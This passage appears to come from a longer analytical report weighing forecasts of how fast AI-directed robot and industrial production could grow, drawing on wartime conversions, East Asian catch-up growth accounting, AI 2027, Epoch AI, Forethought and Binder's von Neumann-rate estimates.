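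The comparison is some evidence that management affects speed even where everyone needs the same materials, but it is weak evidence for the number five. Rocket companies spend much of their time developing new designs, so a gap between two of them may not carry over to factories that copy a finished design. The wartime ramps also had some of the best industrial managers in the country, along with priority access to materials, so the historical record already includes part of the gain from good management. An estimate of how fast a superintelligence could go doesn't by itself establish a floor. Kokotajlo would also need to show that missing parts, permits or customers couldn't hold the ramp below that rate.

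### The conversion in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the same idea into a dated scenario. In its "Race" ending, an AI company chooses not to slow down and its systems become superintelligent by 2028. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and governments waive most regulations. Investors supply trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere build the factories, and an AI system directs every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

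An appendix models this on the wartime conversion, in which governments also redirected raw materials and rerouted transport. In the scenario, existing factories first switch to making robots. The robots help build more efficient factories, which produce better robots. This cycle continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own sources of materials and energy. An economy confined to the zones would double in about a year, but trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster, especially at the start, when there are plenty of existing goods and machines to buy.

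Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that the conversion in their scenario goes about five times faster than the wartime one. They call this a reasonable guess at what a million superintelligences could manage given bottlenecks, but add that they are very uncertain. They don't say which wartime rate they multiplied. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by one of the scenario's authors, describes the conversion as taking one year instead of three, which is a threefold speed-up.

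AI 2027 has companies making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, and these must be able to do factory and construction work. Companies already make about four million wheeled robots and drones a month, but most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière's illustrative scenario has humanoid production at about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. From there, output would have to grow 60-fold in a single year to match AI 2027 if all its robots were humanoids. A fivefold speed-up of the American fighter ramp would mean growth of either 14x or 172x a year, depending on what "faster" means. Sixty-fold growth falls between the two, so AI 2027's note and its numbers are at least compatible, but "5x faster" does very little to narrow down the expected growth rate.

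The appendix also compares a car factory with its own output. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 600,000 tons, though a factory is probably lighter than a skyscraper for its size. The plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in five months or less. Kokotajlo and colleagues infer that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. But the plant assembles steel, glass and batteries made elsewhere, and the calculation leaves out the weight of the plants, mines and power stations needed to make them. A ton of working factory is also harder to make than a ton of cars.

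They think even a one-year doubling time may underestimate how fast growth could be, since some plants and insects reproduce in weeks. In the story, economic growth speeds up about 30-fold over a few years. For an economy that starts out doubling every 20 years, that implies a doubling time of seven or eight months.

Several other works that seem to support the scenario aren't independent of it or of one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with the account of industrial growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which predicts that output could double every few years or even months. That work cites Todd's robot figures. Forethought also refers readers to Todd for estimates of how long a robot ramp would take, and Todd follows Shulman. Kokotajlo repeated the car-factory argument in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The wartime conversion comes up many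 times across these works, but they offer few separate reasons to believe in a fast conversion.

### Epoch AI's six demand shocks

Denain and Rivière use history more systematically in their report for Epoch AI. They compare how fast production grew before and after six demand shocks, and find that a shock raised the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. They then apply that factor to today's robots.

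In Denain and Rivière's illustrative scenario, a demand shock occurs at the end of 2027, when makers are producing 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. Without the shock, three more years at that pace would bring production to 3.2 million a year. They estimate that the shock would raise this to roughly 10–30 million. The table below repeats the calculation for each case separately. Its last column uses a simpler method, in which humanoid production grows at the rate observed after the shock.

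| Case | Annual multiplier before | After | Ratio | Humanoids a year by end of 2030, using the ratio | Using the rate after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 36 million | 4.4 million |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 17 million | 18 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 10 million | 1.4 million |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 320 million | 20 million |
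| World FPV drones | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 5.4 million | 0.5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 million | 1 million |

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers four of the six cases. It leaves out synthetic rubber at the top and FPV drones, the small remotely piloted aircraft common in the Ukraine war, at the bottom. Including both widens the range to 1.2 to 4.65. Compounded over three years, this widens the forecast for humanoids from roughly 10–36 million a year to 5–320 million, so the top of the range goes from about four times the bottom to about 60 times.

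Rubber could reasonably be left out. The United States made almost no synthetic rubber before the war, so the industry's ratio reflects its low starting point more than the demand shock. The industry also took four years to build up, even with massive government funding. American tank production started from very little too, but it is included. The drone figures also look odd. Denain and Rivière write that FPV production began in artisan workshops and rose above two million a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of only 1.32x a year.

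A larger problem is that Denain and Rivière assume a shock multiplies whatever growth rate an industry already has. Humanoid output is already growing 2.5x a year in their scenario, so a factor of 2.2 raises that to 5.5x. None of the six cases in the table grew that fast after its shock. The forecast seems to be based on the historical growth rates, but at the top of its range it does not use them as a ceiling.

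Directly applying the later growth rates of Soviet tanks, artillery shells or FPV drones would put humanoid production below the 3.2 million expected without any shock. It would be strange for a surge in demand to slow an industry down. The likely explanation is that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base and wouldn't last, with or without a shock. Denain and Rivière partly allow for this by lengthening the doubling time from the six months they observed to nine. If it should be longer still, their reference-class forecast is too high.

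For products with longer records, they expect a similar shock to cut doubling times to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones. Arm production now takes eight years to double, so applying their factors to arms alone gives a wider range of 10–20 months.

### What factories and gearboxes would allow

Denain and Rivière also estimate what robot makers would need, because growth rates don't show what would hold production back. Their main example of a fast new factory is Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, compared with two years or more for comparable projects outside China. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6 to 10 months, and Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant to electric vehicles took 8 to 10. Conversion therefore saves a lot of time in Western countries but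 little in China.

Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, far fewer than the 2.1 million who worked in the American aircraft industry at its wartime peak. If this estimate is right, a shortage of assembly workers wouldn't be the main obstacle to this first stage, so AI systems that coached unskilled workers wouldn't speed it up much. The estimate doesn't cover the people who make the parts.

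Parts are a tighter limit. The world already makes more than enough cameras, bearings and batteries for a hundredfold rise in robot production, but existing output of either planetary or cycloidal precision reducers would limit humanoids to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the output of 2025. Sensors and encoders would be the next limit, at about 1.25 million a year. More complex hands would lower these limits. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. They also point out that software has often made up for simple hardware, and that warehouse and light factory work doesn't require fully dexterous hands.

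They expect reducer production to grow at least fourfold by 2030 under current expansion plans, and think that a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Their forecasts for the annual rate of production at the end of 2030 follow largely from these limits:

| Robot type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Would need unusual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
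| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10–30 million estimated from the demand shocks, partly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full production. Here the estimate based on historical precedent is higher than the one based on counting parts and plants, so the precedent is more like a ceiling than a floor.

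But the parts estimate also depends partly on history. If reducer output grew 10- to 30-fold in three years, it would multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, while American wartime aircraft output multiplied by 2.0 a year in number and 2.6 in weight. Denain and Rivière are therefore assuming that gearbox makers could achieve something like a wartime ramp with ordinary human managers and no robots building robots. They can't tell whether the historical cases overstate or understate possible growth, because demand for robots that could replace manual workers might far exceed any in their table, but companies would lack a wartime government's power over whole industries.

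### Ten to twenty years

Timothy B. Lee bases his slower forecast on recent robots, not on the war. In his debate with Cotra, he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Besides delivery robots, he cites Waymo's self-driving taxis as evidence. He says Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Waymo now has working technology but will still need years to build enough cars and get permission to operate them.

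Lee's forecast is less pessimistic about production than it sounds. If there were already 10,000 suitable robots, reaching 100 million in 20 years would require growth of about 1.6x a year, and reaching a billion in 10 years would require 3.2x. American fighter production grew 2.8x a year, which is within that range. Lee differs from Todd and Kokotajlo mainly on the starting point. He doesn't think today's humanoids are suitable, because their hands lack the sensitivity and control of human hands and wear out too quickly.

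Ajeya Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, which are probably useless because of their software. If AI systems became good enough to operate existing robots, they would have many bodies from the first day, with more being built. She asks Lee whether he would simply extend the trend if the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. He agrees that manufacturing growth and falling costs are very predictable once they have begun, and says his remaining doubt is about repair.

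Annual doubling would fit both Cotra's and Lee's timelines. It would raise annual production from 10,000 robots to 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra thinks AI systems would need millions of robot bodies to sustain themselves, so ten years might be enough. Lee has 100 million or more in mind. On these assumptions, much of their disagreement is about the number of robots and whether the ramp has begun, and relatively little is about the growth rate.

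They also disagree about practical knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and the systems to work out the rest by trial and error. In her ten-year forecast, she assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, whereas Lee assumes that a capable robot comes first and mass production follows. The conversion argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because the car plants of 1942 received plane and tank designs that already worked.

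### Guesses and derivations

None of these forecasters derives the speed-up they expect AI to produce. Todd's 2–10x is explicitly a guess, and AI 2027's 5x is a guess that its authors consider reasonable. Kokotajlo's comparison of SpaceX and Blue Origin concerns something observable, but the fivefold gap is his impression, not a measurement. Denain and Rivière's 1.4–2.2x comes from production data, but it measures the effect of a surge in demand under human management. A forecaster who applied it to AI-directed production would have to multiply it by a guess about AI, and could easily count the effect of higher demand twice.

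A derivation would have to break a ramp into steps and estimate which ones AI could shorten. If the steps follow one another and AI could eliminate a share *p* of the total time, then:

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

To make a ramp twice as fast, AI would have to eliminate half of the time it takes. A fivefold speed-up would require eliminating 80% of that time, and a tenfold speed-up 90%. If AI instead made some steps ten times faster, those steps would have to account for 89% of the original time to achieve a fivefold speed-up. Better planning could relax these limits by letting builders do more steps at once, but someone would still have to show which steps can overlap.

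At five times the speed of the factory examples above, a new robot plant in China would take five to eight weeks to build instead of six to nine months, and converting an American car plant would take five to nine weeks. Both times would have to include installing the machines and testing the line. Todd, Kokotajlo and the AI 2027 team may have good reasons to think a superintelligence could do this, but they haven't yet published a schedule showing how all the steps would fit into that time.

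## Is AI-directed expansion more like catch-up growth or growth at the frontier?

East Asia's catch-up growth is a good precedent for AI only if an automated economy would grow mainly by copying factories and methods that already work. If it would grow mainly by inventing new ones, the United States is the better precedent. Output per person there has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century.

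### Why latecomers grew quickly

A country that industrializes late can skip most of the inventing. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that latecomers had an advantage because they could borrow a large backlog of designs and install the newest machines without resistance from people who used the old ones. He accepted that Germany in the later nineteenth century had broadly followed England's earlier path, but he thought that the more backward a country was, the more suddenly its industry tended to grow.

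Economists have argued most about the cases of South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. Sarel (1995) calculates in *Growth in East Asia* that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, while the average resident of a country outside Asia was 72% richer. These gains are equivalent to annual growth of about 6.9% and 1.8%.

These countries grew partly by borrowing designs and partly by putting far more people to work. Young (1994) found in *The Tyranny of Numbers* that the share of Singapore's population in work rose from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990. In South Korea, manufacturing employment grew by 6.3% a year and total employment by 2.8%, as people left farms for factories. Workers also became better educated. The share with at least some secondary education rose from 16% to 66% in Singapore and from about 27% to 75% in South Korea.

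High saving helped pay for machines. Investment rose from 11% of Singapore's output in 1960 to 47% in 1984, and from around 5% of South Korea's in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. These countries bought much of their equipment abroad and paid for it with export earnings. Foreign demand also made it worthwhile to build plants much larger than the home market needed.

### Why frontier economies grow slowly

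A frontier economy has no backlog of foreign designs to draw on, and it already employs most of the people it could employ. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) suggests that frontier growth has held steady at 2% a year because the number of researchers has grown exponentially while each new idea has become harder to find. Davidson gives about a 75% probability that models of this kind are the right explanation.

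Building more machines doesn't solve the problem. The number of workers doesn't rise with the number of machines, so each new machine adds less output than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

For most of history, more output meant, at least roughly, more food, which led to more people and so to more workers and ideas. Davidson thinks this loop explains why world growth accelerated over thousands of years. The loop broke in rich countries in about 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Since then, extra output in these countries has raised incomes instead of population.

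### Separating added inputs from better techniques

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much growth came from adding workers and machines and how much from using them better. The basic equation is:

output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labor's share × labor growth) + productivity growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. They stand in for how strongly output responds to each input, which is correct only if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. Productivity growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the other two terms, so it includes better techniques, better organization and errors in the data.

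In South Korea, capital grew by about 13.7% a year between 1966 and 1990, and labor, adjusted for education, grew by 6.4%. Capital's share of income was about 0.3, so capital contributed 4.1 percentage points of the 10.3% annual output growth and labor contributed 4.5. That leaves 1.7 points for productivity.

Young (1995) did this for all four economies in *The tyranny of numbers*, the published version of his study. The table gives his results as Felipe and McCombie (2023) reproduce them in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude agriculture.

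| Economy, 1966 to 1990 or 1991 | Output growth (% a year) | Points from capital | Points from labor | Points from productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Added inputs account for about two-thirds of growth in Hong Kong and nearly all of it in Singapore. The productivity figures are ordinary by postwar standards. The working version of Young's paper cites estimates of annual productivity growth of 4.1% for Japan and 3.7% for Germany from the early 1950s to 1973, 2.0% for Brazil from 1950 to 1980, and 1.4% for the United States from 1947 to 1973.

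The economists Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau used a different method and found a similar contrast. Their estimates, which appear in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, attribute 14% of South Korea's growth and 49% of America's to technical progress. But South Korea was growing by 8.6% a year and the United States by 3.1%, so technical progress added 1.2 percentage points a year in South Korea and 1.5 in the United States. On these estimates, South Korea grew faster entirely because it added workers and machines faster.

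### The dispute over Young's results

Paul Krugman made the findings famous in 1994 by comparing East Asia with the Soviet Union. He argued that both had grown by adding inputs, and that diminishing returns would eventually slow East Asia as they had slowed the Soviet Union. Park and Lau (2015) divide the debate that followed between accumulationists, who think East Asia grew mainly by adding capital, and assimilationists, who think the hard part was learning to use foreign technology well.

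Richard Nelson and Howard Pack took the assimilationist side in 1999, arguing that new methods in East Asia mostly saved labor, which kept capital's share of income high even as capital became plentiful. Anyone who uses that share in the equation will attribute too much growth to capital. Felipe and McCombie tested how much this could matter. If machines are very poor substitutes for workers, South Korea's estimated productivity growth over 30 years rises from 1.6% a year to 3.6%, and Singapore's from 0.1% to almost 2.6%. But the same correction also raised the figures for rich countries, so East Asia's productivity growth still wasn't exceptional.

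Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) disputed the data in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* If Singapore had accumulated capital as fast as its national accounts indicated, the return on capital should have dropped sharply, but he found that it had stayed constant. He instead estimated productivity growth from wages and returns on capital, and got figures higher than Young's method gives by about one percentage point a year for Taiwan and more than two for Singapore. His results for South Korea and Hong Kong were close to Young's.

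Young replied that Hsieh had ignored taxes and made computational errors, which Hsieh disputed. Fernald and Neiman (2010), in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, later offered a way to reconcile their findings. Singapore's government gave some firms cheap capital, and some also earned monopoly profits, so the market returns Hsieh used didn't reflect those firms' cost of capital. After allowing for this, Fernald and Neiman found that Singapore's technology growth was slightly negative, close to Young's estimate. The favored firms increased their output by almost 10% a year for two decades without improving their technology.

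Felipe and McCombie reject any attempt to divide growth into a share from accumulation and a share from new techniques. They repeat Nelson's comparison with a cake, where it makes no sense to attribute 30% of the result to the flour and 10% to the baker's skill. They also point out that if accumulation accounts for 75% of growth, it doesn't follow that growth would have been 75% as fast without new techniques, because firms would have had less reason to invest.

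This last objection seems right, and it limits what we should infer from Young's table. Still, even with Hsieh's highest estimates of productivity growth, added inputs account for about 60% or more of growth in each of the four economies. East Asia is decent evidence that an economy can grow at 7–10% a year for decades mainly by adding workers and machines, as long as it has useful techniques to apply.

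### The case for treating AI as catch-up growth

Davidson uses a thought experiment to show why an automated economy might grow in the same way. If builders copied every factory, along with every worker inside it, output would double without anyone inventing anything. The copied factories could use the same designs as the originals, because any number of people can use an idea at once.

Frontier countries have the designs to build many more steel mills but lack the workers. Robots that could do any job would end that shortage. Higher output would again increase the supply of labor, as it once did by allowing people to raise more children, but now by producing more robots. Output per human could then grow much faster than 2% a year even without scientific progress, since there would be more factories for the same number of people.

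On this view, the 2% record is the wrong precedent. It measures how fast a country can improve its techniques once it has used up the easy ways to add labor. Robots would put a rich country in a position somewhat like South Korea's in 1966, with a large supply of new workers and proven factories for them to work in.

### The case against

South Korean firms could copy foreign leaders by buying machines that other firms were already running, hiring foreign engineers and visiting working plants. Nobody has yet run a fully automated supply chain from the mine to the finished robot, so there is no working example whose mistakes a newcomer could avoid. The robots are also new designs, and engineers haven't settled how to build a robot hand that lasts.

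Even borrowing technology took East Asian firms enormous effort, as Nelson and Pack emphasize. Kim and Lau estimated that the four economies' level of technology was only about a quarter of America's in 1990, up from a fifth in 1960. Young thought Singapore had suffered from moving into sophisticated industries before it had the skills for them, and a robot industry that changed its designs every year might have the same trouble. But Singapore still grew by 8.7% a year while its productivity barely changed, so poor learning didn't prevent fast growth when the economy was adding enough workers and machines.

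Both arguments can be correct at different times. The first automated gearbox plant is a frontier project, and its builders will have to learn by trial and error what breaks. The hundredth can be a copy of the first, much as countries catching up copy plants that already work elsewhere. This suggests using frontier experience to estimate when an automated supply chain will first work, and catch-up experience to estimate how fast it could then spread. General-purpose robots would shorten the first stage if they could work in factories designed for people, because engineers would have much less to redesign.

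### Are catch-up rates a ceiling?

East Asian growth came partly from changes that a country can make only once. Singapore could not double the share of its population in work again, since that share had already reached 51%. It also could not keep quadrupling the share of workers with a secondary education. As these sources of growth ran down, fewer and fewer new workers would have been available to operate new machines.

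Robots might remove this limit, and Young's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If South Korea's effective workforce had grown as fast as its capital, at 13.7% a year instead of 6.4%, and everything else had stayed the same, output would have grown by about 15% a year and doubled every four and a half years instead of nearly every seven. That average would have matched South Korea's best single year. The same calculation for Singapore gives less than 12%. So catch-up rates are not a strict ceiling for an economy that can make workers, but removing the labor limit alone would not have brought either country near 30%. To reach that rate, South Korea would also have needed its capital to grow almost twice as fast as it did.

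The calculation may underestimate growth, since faster growth would have left more output to invest. Skill might also be easier to supply, because companies could copy a trained AI system into each new robot, while South Korea needed a generation to educate its workforce.

On the other hand, East Asia had help from trade with the rest of the world, which a world economy cannot have. Krugman noted that Singapore's imports were worth well over 100% of its output, because its factories processed so many foreign parts and materials. When a Singaporean plant needed a machine tool, it could buy one from an economy hundreds of times larger. An automated region, such as one of the special economic zones in the AI 2027 scenario, could do the same at first, so catch-up rates are most relevant while the region is small. If automation spread to the whole world, every mine, machine-tool plant and power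 station would have to expand too, and there would be no outside buyers to make up for weak demand.

I would not treat catch-up rates as a floor on AI-directed growth, because catch-up economies relied on equipment from outside. A robot economy that became large before it could make its own equipment might grow more slowly than South Korea did.

### How growth history enters the debate

Davidson considers the objection that world growth cannot reach 30% a year because even China never sustained more than 10% during its catch-up. He replies that the same reasoning would have failed before, since world growth of 0.3% a year in 1400 was higher than anything seen earlier, and so was 3% in 1900. He adds that large economies have already grown at 10%, and that 30% is only three times faster. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months.

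The reply shows that past growth rates don't set a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that the next increase is near. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and hundreds more to reach 3%. A curve fitted to the whole series has world output approaching infinity by 2047, but Davidson doesn't trust it because it assumes that more output still produces more people. He would trust such models again only if AI could replace human workers. He also admits that the ancient data are poor and that many historians of growth see a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a long acceleration.

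If robots can replace workers, he puts the chance of 30% growth at more than one in three. He puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30%. Together, these imply a chance of more than 10%, and an appendix gives his overall estimate as about 30%. In 2021 he doubted that explosive growth would come within 20 years, partly because the economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of it in American data and found few. Those data ended in 2014, so they provide little evidence about recent AI.

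The economist Samuel Hammond draws nearly the opposite lesson from growth history. He argues that China's 10% growth came from a much lower base, and compares the difference to accelerating in a car, where people can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. He expects AI to raise growth for a while, as electrification did, before growth settles down again. He also cites an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years.

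The car comparison works better for laws and institutions than for factories. A low base helped China because it could borrow foreign techniques and employ underused workers. In an AI-directed expansion, robots would supply the labor. Hammond also notes that migrants from poor countries quickly close 40% or more of the wage gap with native-born Americans. He takes this as evidence that technology and institutions make countries rich, rather than accumulated inputs. But it also suggests that new workers can be highly productive when they join an economy that already has the technology and institutions, and the copying argument depends on that.

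Hammond's more technical objection is that models of explosive growth depend on a knife-edge condition. If doubling all the inputs an economy can produce yields slightly less than double the output, growth eventually slows. Scarce land or minerals could easily have this effect. Over a single ramp, though, the slowdown might be small. If doubling those inputs raised output by 87%, and the economy invested a constant share of output, capital would grow only about a fifth more slowly after a tenfold expansion, ignoring wear and tear. The objection is therefore strong against growth that accelerates forever, but much weaker against several fast doublings.

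A sceptic in an online discussion of AI timelines claimed that growth above 30% a year has come only from recovery after a disaster, usually a war, or from a huge resource find in a poor country, such as Guyana's oil. The American wartime peak of 18.9% and the East Asian peaks of about 15% are consistent with this. Recovery doesn't guarantee such fast growth. China's output fell by 36% between 1959 and 1962, then grew by an average of about 15% a year over the next four years.

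In both of the sceptic's cases, most of what growth required already existed. A country recovering from war still has skilled people and often usable roads and plants, while Guyana could call on foreign oil companies with money and equipment. An automated economy would have the designs and, once robots worked well, the labor, but it would still have to build most of its factories, mines and power stations. This is a good reason to doubt that growth would reach 30% soon after the first capable robots appear, but a weaker reason to doubt it later, because an automated economy could manufacture workers and none of the countries in the record could.

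## How fast could production grow if workers could be manufactured?

Forethought and Binder estimate that an economy able to manufacture its own workers might double its physical output about once a year. No large economy has come close to that, even in wartime or during catch-up growth. This is the main argument that past ramps understate how fast AI-directed production could grow.

### How robots would remove the labor limit

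Wartime aircraft makers could multiply their workforce about 20 times only by drawing workers from the rest of the economy. The economy as a whole had no similar reserve to draw on. Labor was one of the limits on wartime output, and it is the one that robots could remove.

If robots could do the work, growth could feed on itself:

1. Existing factories build robots, and AI systems control them.
2. The robots staff mines, steel mills, power stations and factories that would otherwise lack workers.
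3. Those plants produce more materials, machines and robots.
4. The new robots staff the new plants, and the cycle repeats on a larger scale.

Because the number of workers can grow along with the number of machines, each new machine can add as much output as the last, without the diminishing returns of an ordinary economy. Forethought expects a large collection of factories and machines that can together make more of everything in it, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

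By itself, this cycle produces fast growth at a steady rate. Growth would speed up only if something else changed, for example if robots became cheaper to make. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would also accelerate the transformation, but might not cause it alone.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note, estimate the doubling time of robots in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. The first method asks how long American manufacturers take to produce as much value as their own buildings and machines are worth:

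doubling time = physical capital ÷ value added per year

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion = 2.1 years

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials and parts it bought. The note takes these figures for 2022 from the Bureau of Economic Analysis but labels them billions. They must be trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses the same agency's data, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio. The note's summary table also inverts the formula, but its worked example is correct.

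Davidson and Hadshar then make three adjustments to the two-year doubling time. Labor is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, so if robots cost as much as people, only half the value added would be left to reinvest, and the doubling time would be 4.2 years. But automated factories could run day and night, which they expect to more than offset this. If the longer hours exactly offset the cost of robots, the doubling time returns to 2.1 years. The further drop to between six months and a year depends on their guess that very capable AI could make the same equipment 2 to 4 times as productive.

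The division also leaves out compounding and wear. New machines can help make more machines before the first doubling is complete, which would shorten the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.4. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, it would rise to 1.8 years.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose a robot could work three times as many hours as the average worker and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

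They don't believe the five months, because of the cost problem that Shulman raised: a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so within one doubling. If the number of robots doubled every *T* years, the factory's share of the cost would rise by a factor of 10 ÷ *T*. In the worst case, the whole $100,000 is factory cost:

$240,000 × *T* = $100,000 × 10 ÷ *T*, so *T* = 2.0 years

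Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of one to two years. They suppose that half the cost of making a robot is for human thinking, which AI would supply almost free, and so halve their estimate to about a year or less. That is slightly too large a cut. If factory costs make up the other half, the equation gives 1.4 years, because doubling faster makes the factories more expensive.

The wage is a bigger problem. A robot could earn $240,000 a year while workers are scarce, but earnings per robot would fall as the number of robots grew. The payback time is therefore good evidence that companies would want to buy early robots, but weaker evidence about how fast a large robot population could grow. Davidson and Hadshar also trust this method less than the first. Their conclusions range from about a year to "a few years", which is reasonable given the rough inputs. For comparison, they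 say the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

### The von Neumann rate

Neither method follows the whole supply chain. A robot factory needs mines, power stations, roads and buildings, and some of these require far more capital per dollar of output than a factory does. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes them by using input-output tables, the government's tables of what industries buy from one another.

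Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with 398 sectors from the American tables for 2017 and adds two more, robots and computing. For each sector, he works out which goods it uses up, what equipment and buildings it needs, and how fast they wear out. He then looks for the self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. At that rate every industry grows in step, and for every good:

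output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out capital + (growth rate × stock in use as capital)

The von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate at which some mix of industries can satisfy this equation for all goods at once.

A two-industry economy shows how this works. One industry makes machines, which here include robots and buildings, and the other makes materials. Each machine in the first industry makes one new machine a year and uses up half a ton of materials. Each machine in the second makes one ton of materials a year. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

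Suppose there are 100 machines making machines and 50 making materials. The second group produces 50 tons a year, exactly what the first group needs to make 100 new machines. Fifteen of those replace worn-out ones, leaving a gain of 85 on a stock of 150:

growth rate = 85 ÷ 150 = 0.57 a year

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.57 = 1.2 years

The annual multiplier is about 1.76x instead of 1.57x because new machines start work as soon as they are finished.

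Growth depends heavily on the mix of industries. With 30 machines making machines and 120 making materials, the same economy would gain only 15 machines a year, or 10%, and most of its materials would go to waste. Labor could also limit growth: if each machine needed a human operator and there were only 150 people, a 151st machine would stand idle. The economy would then need just 15 new machines a year as replacements and might as well use the rest of its capacity for consumer goods.

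Binder assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, so a ton of steel always takes the same amount of ore, coal and electricity. He argues that his economy needs no new ideas to grow because it can build more workers and copy what it already has. It does need one new technology, AI and robots that can do all the work. He assumes robot bodies cost about $30,000 each.

### How fast Binder's economy would grow

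Binder includes the cost of robots and computing and calculates a growth rate of 0.56 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years, if plants run as much as they do now. If plants had staff around the clock and stopped only for things like maintenance and tool changes, the rate would be 0.79 and the doubling time about ten and a half months. If they never stopped, the rate would be 1.26 and the doubling time about six and a half months. He expects a robot economy's rate to fall between 0.79 and 1.26.

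*The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds several complications. The table converts the results to doubling times in years, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Staff around the clock | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
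| Buildings and equipment take time to enter service | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Construction delays lengthen the economy's doubling time by much less than the delays themselves. Builders add materials gradually, so a factory that takes two years to build ties up its materials for about one year on average. With plants staffed around the clock, a one-year wait for all buildings would lengthen the doubling time from about ten and a half months to 14, and a two-year wait would lengthen it to 17. The economy can double in less time than it takes to build a factory because builders start more factories each month than the month before.

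Consumption makes a larger difference. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming now and having more later. Binder thinks competition might push people to save more than the model predicts. If two countries started at the same size, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. But people could also decide they had enough, and input-output tables don't show how much they would want.

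The calculation assumes no foreign trade, so Binder's economy, unlike those of East Asia, has to make its own machine tools. He gets similar results for other rich countries. With free labor, and excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data look unreliable, doubling times range from about 1.0 years for France to 1.8 for Germany.

The result is more sensitive to the cost of AI labor than Binder suggests. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his more detailed calculation it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants running as they do now. The true cost could also be more than ten times his estimate. His computing figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed a hundred times as many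 chips as he assumes, chip factories would take up a large part of the economy.

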